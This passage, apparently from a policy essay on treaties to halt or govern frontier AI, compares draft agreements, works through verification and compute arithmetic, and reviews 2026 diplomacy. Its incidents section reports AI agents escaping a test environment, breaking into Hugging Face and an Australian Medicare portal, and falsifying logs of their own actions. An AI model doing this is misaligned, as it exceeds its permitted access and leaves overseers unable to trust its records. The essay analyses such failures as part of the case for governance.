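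A framework convention could therefore let governments announce an agreement while postponing the hard questions. Cass-Beggs and colleagues try to avoid this by calling for the convention and its first protocols as soon as possible. That would save time but lose much of the advantage of starting with easy commitments, because negotiators would face the disputes over inspection and prohibited AI almost immediately.

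Cass-Beggs and colleagues make a stronger argument about benefits. They think countries and companies are more likely to accept and honour promises to share the gains from AI if those promises are made before the gains arrive. One example is the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to donate all profits above a very high level, such as 1% of the world economy. Aschenbrenner would make the main offer after winning, when the United States would have the least need to be generous. An early promise is still hard to enforce, but poorer countries could bargain over it while their cooperation still mattered.

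### An example of when cheating pays

All these plans eventually need governments to keep an agreement they could break. A simple calculation shows how progress on safety could make that harder. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real country's behaviour.

Suppose a government gains *g* from cheating if nobody catches it, and loses *L* if somebody does. The chance of being caught is *p*, and complying brings neither a gain nor a loss. The expected value of cheating is

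(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*

Complying pays at least as well when this is zero or less, which means

*p* ≥ *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*)

With a gain of 4 and a loss of 6, inspectors need a 40% chance of catching the cheat. If the gain rises to 14, they need a 70% chance.

Safety research could cause such a rise. Suppose a government gains 20 from a secret project if it keeps control of the resulting AI and loses 20 if it doesn't. The gain from undetected cheating then depends on how likely the government thinks it is to keep control.

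| Believed chance of keeping control | Gain from undetected cheating | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 4 | 40% |
| 85% | 14 | 70% |
| 100% | 20 | 77% |

A government that thinks superintelligence is probably uncontrollable has little reason to cheat, so even weak inspection may be enough. As safety research succeeds, cheating becomes more tempting and the agreement needs better verification. If each inspection had an independent 20% chance of finding a secret project, three inspections would be enough at first, but six would be needed once the government expected to keep control 85% of the time. A plan that puts safety before stability would therefore have to strengthen its inspections while the research was still under way, because waiting until AI was safe could leave the agreement weakest when a secret project was most attractive.

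Larger penalties could partly make up for a low chance of detection. With a gain of 14 and a detection chance of 40%, the penalty would have to rise from 6 to 21. Sabotage that only destroyed the project might be far too small a penalty, which is the objection Rehman and colleagues make to MAIM. A cheat that succeeded in building controllable superintelligence might also escape punishment, so detection has to come early enough to stop the project.

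More detailed models make different assumptions about risk. A RAND study of the AI race treats the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and perceived risks such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons and war. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate as development continues, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. This is consistent with the simple example, since a shared danger lowers the value of racing.

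The example leaves out the size of the lead, although *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that governments' incentives may be sensitive to the gap between the leading country and the next. It also considers only one government, when in practice each may cheat because it suspects the other. A government that expects its rival to break the agreement loses something by complying, so it needs more reassurance than the formula suggests. False alarms also matter, especially if the response to a suspected violation is an attack. Neither government can observe what the other believes about safety. They could share their safety research to reduce this uncertainty, but Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing complex safety technology requires a high degree of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

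## 2025 and 2026: draft treaties that halt development until it is safe

Hendrycks and his co-authors rejected a voluntary moratorium because governments could neither verify nor enforce one. Other groups spent 2025 working out what an enforceable halt might look like. Their proposals differ widely on the conditions for starting and ending a halt.

### Three conditions for a halt

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) makes the mildest proposal, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Companies could keep developing AI above a compute threshold as long as national AI safety institutes accepted the risk. The institutes would set the threshold, test each model at intervals during its development and examine its internal workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the company pause. The same rules would apply to an international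 laboratory such as MAGIC.

The treaty relies on tests that are not yet adequate for this purpose. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that could persuade politicians to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a biological weapon.

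The wording also doesn't make clear what an institute should recommend when it cannot tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, which may be the usual case. The institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose such a risk, but governments are required to order a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that developers might have to keep risks below a set probability, as American nuclear regulators ask for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core, but nobody can yet calculate that probability for loss of control.

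The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Governments would lift it only once most scientists agreed that developers could proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. Early signatories included AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

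The statement is short and does not specify who would measure the consensus. No such consensus exists today. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% of those who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. A government eager to restart development could still declare a consensus by asking only the scientists who agreed with it. Public support would be hard to measure in China, where people cannot vote the government out.

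MIRI's draft of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop large-scale training as soon as it took effect. MIRI argues that nobody can predict how much training produces a dangerous system, so the limit has to be well below the amount that might. It also wants training to stop before anyone has produced such a system, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would be much more intrusive.

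| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Statement on Superintelligence | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the halt | Safety institutes judge a model's risk unacceptable | Governments adopt the prohibition | The agreement takes effect |
| What stops | Development of that model | Development of superintelligence | Large training runs and some research |
| Who could end it | The institutes | Not specified | The United States and China together |
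| What would justify ending it | Acceptable risk | Scientific consensus and public support | Not fixed, but MIRI suggests several conditions |

The conditional treaty would be the easiest to sign, because it requires nothing of a country until the institutes raise an alarm. But by then the company has spent its money, and the dangerous model exists and can be copied by a thief. The institutes are also government bodies. The United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping "safety" from the title, and a government that wanted to avoid a pause could interfere with its institute much more than that.

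### What MIRI's draft requires

MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. The draft therefore begins with a coalition of the two, which other states would join. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern the coalition by consensus. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would track chips, run inspections and propose changes to the limits. Either government could veto its decisions.

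The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so the agency would presume that any unauthorised training above the limits was an attempt to build it. The limits are:

- above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model;
- above 10^23 operations, nobody may carry out further training on a model that already existed when the agreement took effect;
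- above 10^22 operations, a developer must first report its code, data and expected compute.

American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the agency could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The upper limit matches the one in Miotti's 2023 treaty and is below what some companies were already using, such as the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025, and the draft would let people keep using them.

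Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, place it in a declared facility and give the agency a register of the chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips and destroy old ones only under supervision. Inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Chips that could report this automatically might take another two to five years to develop.

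The restrictions on research are the most unusual part. MIRI's *Summary* mainly targets training methods that would greatly increase general capabilities or reduce the compute needed, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training a model across scattered computers. Research on medical diagnosis and industrial automation would still be allowed. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, so governments could verify compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. It regrets the ban but considers it necessary, and concedes that a government could misuse the power to track researchers.

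If one country suspected another of cheating, the accused would have five days to respond. The coalition could then demand more monitoring, impose sanctions or, as a last resort, support a cyberattack or military strike on the suspected facility. A country that attacked would have to publicly explain why, limit the damage and stop once the forbidden work stopped. These rules would make sabotage more predictable than it is under MAIM, where each government decides for itself.

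But they would do little if the United States or China cheated. The council that reviews whether an attack was justified acts by consensus, so the accused government could block any finding against itself. In 1946 Baruch wanted to remove the veto over punishment, and the Soviet Union refused. MIRI's draft keeps the veto, which is probably the only way to get both governments to join, but each would ultimately have to rely on its own means of stopping the other.

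A country could leave after 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year the coalition could act to ensure that the country did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence, and the country would have to cooperate. A small state might have to hand over its chips, but the United States and China seem very unlikely to dismantle their data centres.

### How long sixteen chips would take

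MIRI set the cluster limit so that anyone using unmonitored chips would need an impractically long time for a forbidden run. An H100 can perform 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. If 16 of them do useful work 40% of the time, together they perform

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second

At that speed, 10^24 operations would take about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, and 10^22 operations would take about 18 days. MIRI estimates around one week for the smaller run because it assumes greater efficiency. H100s work about twice as fast with less precise numbers, and a developer who used less precise numbers and kept the chips busy half the time would need about a week for 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24.

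Even two years is a long time to hide an illegal training run, so the limit works reasonably well at first, but better algorithms would erode it. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the five-year run would shrink as follows.

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 16 chips | Cluster that would still need five years |
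|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months | 5 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 203 days | 2 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 68 days | Less than 1 chip |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 23 days | Less than 1 chip |

Soon after the fourth year, a developer could train, without having to report it, a system as capable as the strictest limit had originally allowed. The agency could keep lowering the limits, but by the third year it would be trying to monitor single chips. This is the best argument for restricting research, because a halt that limited only compute would last a few years at most. Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. One such discovery would shorten the five-year training run to about eight months.

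Lowering the limits would be a political problem too. The agency's director-general could tighten them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either government could withhold approval if it wanted to continue medium-sized training. The limits would then stay the same while the systems they permitted grew more capable.

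Enforcing the cluster limit also requires finding the clusters that exceed it. MIRI thinks intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, and that domestic authorities would have to find smaller ones through sales records, interviews and police work. A secret centre with 10,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about three days. Detecting clusters of between 16 and 10,000 chips therefore depends on the honesty of the government of the country they are in, or on a whistleblower.

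### The precedents and the missing agency

MIRI's annotations give an arms-control precedent for most provisions. The preamble is modeled on that of the NPT, but the NPT was meant to contain a weapon that already existed. MIRI cites the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning something in advance. Several other precedents worked less smoothly than the annotations suggest.

| Provision | Precedent | What happened |
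|---|---|---|
| A numerical limit on training | Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons | It entered into force only in 1990, after years of dispute over verification |
| A limit below what countries already have | Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped large warships | It ended in 1936, after Japan withdrew |
| A register of chip clusters | START I of 1991, under which Washington and Moscow exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons | They carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years |
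| Inspections at short notice | Chemical Weapons Convention | No state requested one in the first 25 years |
| Restrictions on research | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made nuclear weapons information secret from its creation | The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later |

START I is the most encouraging of these, because both rivals wanted to reduce the danger and each could count the other's missiles. The Atomic Energy Act is a poor model for an international halt, because the United States used secrecy to keep its lead. A better model, cited by MIRI, is the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. AI researchers whose field was shut down would need something similar, and their salaries are much higher.

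MIRI also compares the Executive Council with the "NPT's Board of Governors". The board belongs to the IAEA, has 35 members and can decide by vote. A council of two governments, each with a veto, is closer to the commission that the United States and the Soviet Union set up under SALT to discuss suspected violations. Such a commission can clear up misunderstandings but cannot overrule either party.

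Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, needs a special arrangement because Beijing regards it as part of China. MIRI proposes to copy the arrangement for nuclear inspections, in which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. (Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970, although MIRI writes that Taiwan never signed it.) The precedent is useful, but chip factories matter far more to Taiwan's economy and security than nuclear power stations do.

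When negotiators finished the NPT in 1968, the IAEA had existed for eleven years and already had safeguards rules and inspectors. The treaty could therefore require members to accept IAEA safeguards and leave the details to later agreements between each country and the agency. No international body has inspectors who know how to examine AI chips, so MIRI's draft agreement has to create one and give it a structure, a budget and powers. The draft also includes MIRI's best guesses for the limits, which makes the proposal clearer but gives negotiators more numbers to dispute.

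The 120-day deadline looks very tight for an agency that would not yet exist. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and a preparatory commission recruited and trained inspectors before the convention entered into force in 1997. An AI agency would need similar preparation, which governments would have to start before they had agreed on the halt.

### How a halt would end

MIRI suggests that governments could lift the limits once alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had solved problems for years and experts agreed that its methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project, and they might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. MIRI leaves the details open. Under its outline of the articles, the parties would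 review the agreement every three years, and fundamental changes would require consensus on the council.

Critics object that this is not much of a plan for restarting development, and that a long halt could end badly. Governments change, and one may eventually withdraw or cheat. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that no pause can stop every secret project, and that the risk of one succeeding grows with the length of the pause. If a halt collapsed after 15 years, developers could suddenly use all the chips and ideas accumulated by then, with little experience of systems more capable than those built before the halt.

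The best-known alternative is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a small research organisation, published in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Thomas Larsen. Both worked on AI 2027, an earlier scenario about a race to superintelligence. Plan A is a recommendation written as a story, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes as "what we think should happen, not what will happen". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

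Plan A also begins with a halt. Each country declares its compute, and the whole world temporarily stops new training while governments negotiate. Training then resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms. A consortium decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use. It also steers companies towards making progress through larger training runs, which governments can see and limit, rather than through better algorithms. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, and that even this slower development could double the world economy every year.

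Supporters of Plan A want safety researchers to study the most capable systems they can still control and use them as assistants. MIRI's draft would leave researchers with models from before the halt. MIRI replies that the first systems able to help with the hardest alignment problems may be too dangerous to trust, and that less capable ones may not be good enough. The main disagreement is over whether an assistant can be both useful and controllable. If it can, a complete halt wastes time that may be limited. Otherwise, Plan A brings the danger closer in the hope of reducing it.

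Defenders of the halt answer the complaint about restarting by saying that the agency could loosen the limits when researchers produced convincing evidence, and could already permit larger runs for medicine, self-driving cars or safety testing. They argue that people who understand the evidence would be better placed to write the conditions for restarting than anyone drafting a treaty now. If the agency began approving more capable systems, the result would look a lot like Plan A.

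That reply is fair but incomplete, because the agency would need the consent of both governments. If the United States expected to lead once training resumed, China would have a reason to insist that the science was not ready, and might be right. A deadlock on the council would prolong the halt indefinitely and tempt the government that wanted to resume to withdraw. Plan A does not clearly solve this problem either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all use of compute, but contains no procedures for deciding what to allow.

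Plan A may also make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers what would happen if AI systems then began improving AI without restraint, often called an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would once have taken a year would therefore take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). A defector could also immediately use every published algorithm that the consortium had banned.

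The same arithmetic applies to a halt if companies keep buying chips to run existing models. MIRI allows this, under monitoring, to preserve the benefits of current AI. It acknowledges that a country could use these chips to break out of the halt quickly, whereas rebuilding after the destruction of all AI chips and the factories that make them might take a decade or more. The danger of a sudden leap therefore depends at least as much on how many chips exist as on whether companies may train with them. A halt that also limited chip production would be more expensive than either plan but safer in this respect.

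People who agree on the need to slow down disagree about whether to publish algorithms. A reader who replied to AI Futures Project feared that somebody would publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict such knowledge to cleared researchers under American and Chinese observation. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the method and could each use it in secret. Publication gives outsiders a better chance to notice danger, but it also gives the method to more people. MIRI's research ban avoids this choice only as long as it prevents such methods from being discovered.

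Kokotajlo and colleagues also expect new technology to strengthen their deal. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a passage in which agreements become "more stable than ever, because it's so hard to cheat" once human lie detectors work well. Reliable lie detectors would help any of these treaties, but nobody has built one, so no government can count on them. The two camps disagree less than their arguments suggest. *Plan A by AI 2040* includes a long shutdown, called Plan S, among the alternatives to its own proposal, and one reply from AI Futures Project says that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

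### Political will and the pace of progress

MIRI admits that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist, and suggests approaching it in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, begin tracking chips domestically, and fund research on verification. Next, they would open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other in advance about major training runs. Later, they would negotiate limits and test inspection methods together. Finally, they would sign the halt agreement and persuade other countries to join.

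This order resembles nuclear history, in which the hotline and satellite monitoring came before inspectors. It would also give the new agency time to train staff. But the early steps might reduce the pressure for later ones, as the Partial Test Ban did. MIRI expects that a crisis, a popular movement or a better understanding among politicians could speed up the process.

Plan A needs almost as much political will. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the plan depends on joint regulation with China. In the story, a series of alarming events convinces the American government that it cannot control AI while the race continues. One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement doubted that politicians would connect AI with China in this way by 2028, and thought a government that took the danger seriously would more likely seize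 the AI companies.

The stages would take years, and MIRI warns that AI progress could make the proposed limits inadequate in the meantime. MIRI judged that the proposal would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025. At the pace METR measured, the length of task that AI can complete has grown about tenfold since then. MIRI had already noticed a weakness in limiting only training, since models that reason for longer before answering gain ability from the compute people use to run them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* appeared again in conference proceedings in July 2026, still with the warning that new capabilities or methods could make the agreement less effective.

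MIRI wanted to halt development before AI could automate AI research, but by December 2026 AI was already doing a growing share of that research. A government that adopted the draft treaty unchanged would stop companies from training larger models but leave the existing ones running. Its inspectors would have to determine whether a data centre was using permitted models to serve customers or to search for better algorithms.

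## 2026: AI incidents and the diplomacy that followed

MIRI expects that a crisis could speed up an agreement to halt AI development, and the Plan A scenario depends on a series of alarming events. Several such events happened in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. By late November, heads of government and company leaders had discussed the risks of AI at the United Nations and in Washington, Paris and Shenzhen, but their agreements so far require very little.

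### The incidents

In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister then called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, of which 700 took part in the attack. Some of the agents falsified the records of their own activity, which is a problem for any treaty whose inspectors would rely on such records.

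OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly and reported it to the European Commission's AI Office. It had not reported a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach.

Another event was potentially more dangerous, although no AI system escaped anyone's control. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, retells a CNN story about an incident in spring 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran. An American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied on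 four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it knew nothing about the incident.

None of these events resembles Hiroshima, and they resemble Chernobyl only partly. Like Chernobyl, the Medicare breach was an accident that crossed a national border, and the affected government heard about it late. But Chernobyl killed people and made land uninhabitable, while nobody is known to have died in the AI incidents. Radiation also revealed the Chernobyl accident to other countries within two days. The AI incidents left no comparable trace, so governments depended heavily on OpenAI to tell them what its agents had done.

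The break-ins have more in common with the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, which did little immediate harm but showed that controls people had relied on did not work. The cargo ship incident most resembles the Norwegian rocket scare of 1995, which led only to plans for a warning centre.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 1,664 cases of AI acting out of control by August, 306 of them in July, according to Huxiu. Most were presumably minor. Frequent small failures may prompt less government action than one large failure would, because people get used to them.

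### What companies have to report

The European Union had a reporting law before the incidents, but the Hugging Face attack exposed gaps in the law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of frontier models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. As LawAI explains, the Hugging Face attack could plausibly qualify only as harm to property, but lawyers tend to read "property" in the Act as physical objects.

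The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but they do not bind companies or courts. The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market. The model most responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. A publicly released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, which gave the AI Office a stronger case for requiring a report. An attack by internal models alone might have gone unreported.

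California's law has higher thresholds. Theft of a frontier model or loss of control over one counts only if somebody is injured or killed, and a risk counts as catastrophic only from 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to know whether its internal model qualifies. The model did real damage but may have been trained with too little compute for the law to cover it, which illustrates the weakness of compute thresholds.

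California is now trying to repair its rules through an executive order that directs state officials to recommend a wider definition of reportable incidents. LawAI wants developers to report any escape from their controls and any autonomous cyberattack, whether or not it causes harm, and wants the state to be able to compel records and testimony. This fits the pattern in nuclear governance, where governments respond to a discovered failure by strengthening an existing institution.

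There was no international institution to strengthen. After Chernobyl, states took only five months to accept a duty to warn one another of nuclear accidents, but no treaty obliged the United States to tell Australia that an American company's agent had entered an Australian system. European regulators may share what they learn with their American counterparts but are not required to.

The International Health Regulations are a stricter model than the Chernobyl conventions. States adopted the current version in 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic. Under it, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing a potential international emergency. A similar deadline for AI would work only if companies had to tell their own governments at least as quickly.

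### The United Nations

In June 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that the technology was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", as Johnson reports in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres urged countries to agree on how to test AI systems, measure their risks and assign responsibility for them. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that frontier models could deceive people and recognise when somebody was testing them.

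Much of the Dialogue concerned other problems. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the initiatives Guterres announced there: a child safety pledge, a network and a fund to help poorer countries, and a scheme for companies to disclose their environmental impact. None of these limits frontier AI, though they may well be useful, and the help for poorer countries resembles the benefits that brought members to the IAEA.

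The Dialogue was not a response to that summer's incidents either. The General Assembly had set its terms in 2025, the attack on Hugging Face came after the meeting ended, and Australia did not yet know about its own breach. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, they will double more than twice in the ten months between meetings.

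On 28 July employees of several frontier AI companies published a statement, Pacing the Frontier, asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their approach matches the order Baker recommended for verification, which is to develop the methods first and make the political decision later.

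The incidents had a more visible effect in September, when world leaders met in New York. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that on 21 September the scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack. The same day, a group led by Norway and Finland jointly called for control of frontier AI.

The original list in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatures but covers 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, counts 22 countries. The list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain, France or India.

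The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing with independent evaluators before release, and they want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

This is the closest a group of governments has come to proposing an IAEA for AI. In 1953, Eisenhower led the strongest nuclear power and offered its uranium, but the countries behind the 2026 call do not lead in frontier AI and have offered no comparable inducement. They also ask only to "explore" the idea, and have proposed no draft statute or deadline.

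The most original part is the power to convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. This would give governments a fixed occasion to meet without waiting for an accident. But somebody has to measure the model's capabilities and report them honestly, so the institution would need much of its verification system in place before it could call its first meeting.

On 22 September Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day the Security Council heard from Sam Altman, whose company's agents had carried out the attack; Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which had been attacked; and Dario Amodei. All three called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The Council can impose binding duties on every state, but the United States could veto any resolution that did so.

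The signatories of the September call have some leverage without the United States. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A club of supplier countries could in principle make access to such equipment conditional on inspections, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does with nuclear exports. None of the signatories has proposed this, and the American government would surely resist if the conditions applied to its own companies.

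### The American-Chinese incident channel

Although Trump rejected international governance, he made a bilateral arrangement with China that week. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, and China confirmed the results the next day.

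The official American and Chinese texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The American text also refers to "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so an American promise to discuss SI is not necessarily a promise to discuss systems that outperform the best humans.

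American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, so there was some groundwork, as there had been for the hotline. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, hoped to agree on major risks such as runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

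Commentators soon compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 agreement that set up that line was much more specific, naming the cable route and the equipment, and the line was working ten weeks after the signing. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the AI channel. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

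The hotline also had a different purpose. Leaders could use it to discuss any emergency, whereas a government using the AI channel has to admit that one of its own country's systems has gone wrong. A better precedent is the agreement of September 1971 in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. That promise worked between governments that owned their nuclear weapons, but AI companies own most frontier models. The Australian case suggests that a government may hear about an incident months afterwards, so a fast international channel depends on strict domestic reporting.

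The Chinese outlet Huxiu describes another difficulty, a disagreement over who decides that an incident threatens national security. China insists that neither side should define the threshold alone. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a party that fails to report. An agreement on all this would be closer to the notification convention adopted after Chernobyl than to a telephone line.

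### What happened in November

Bessent raised expectations for the next round in a speech on 10 November. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the hope that the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and lead the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the United States announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres.

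Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had discussed SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told other Pacific leaders the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control.

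The most definite result concerned military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the principle as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This principle extends a November 2024 understanding in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

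Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work. Compliance would be very hard to verify, since an inspector cannot tell from outside whether an officer considered a recommendation or merely approved it. The cargo ship incident also shows how little the principle may require. Humans took part at every stage of that operation, and most of them believed the chatbot's report. One analyst checked the report, which prevented the boarding.

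The leaders' meeting therefore took place, but it is less clear whether the promised AI dialogue did. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. On 24 November, the caption to Gilad Abiri's column in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as due that month. Officials may have counted the Shenzhen talks as the dialogue, met privately, or missed the date. Abiri thought the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system, which would extend the talks from accidents to prevention.

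### Paris and the G20

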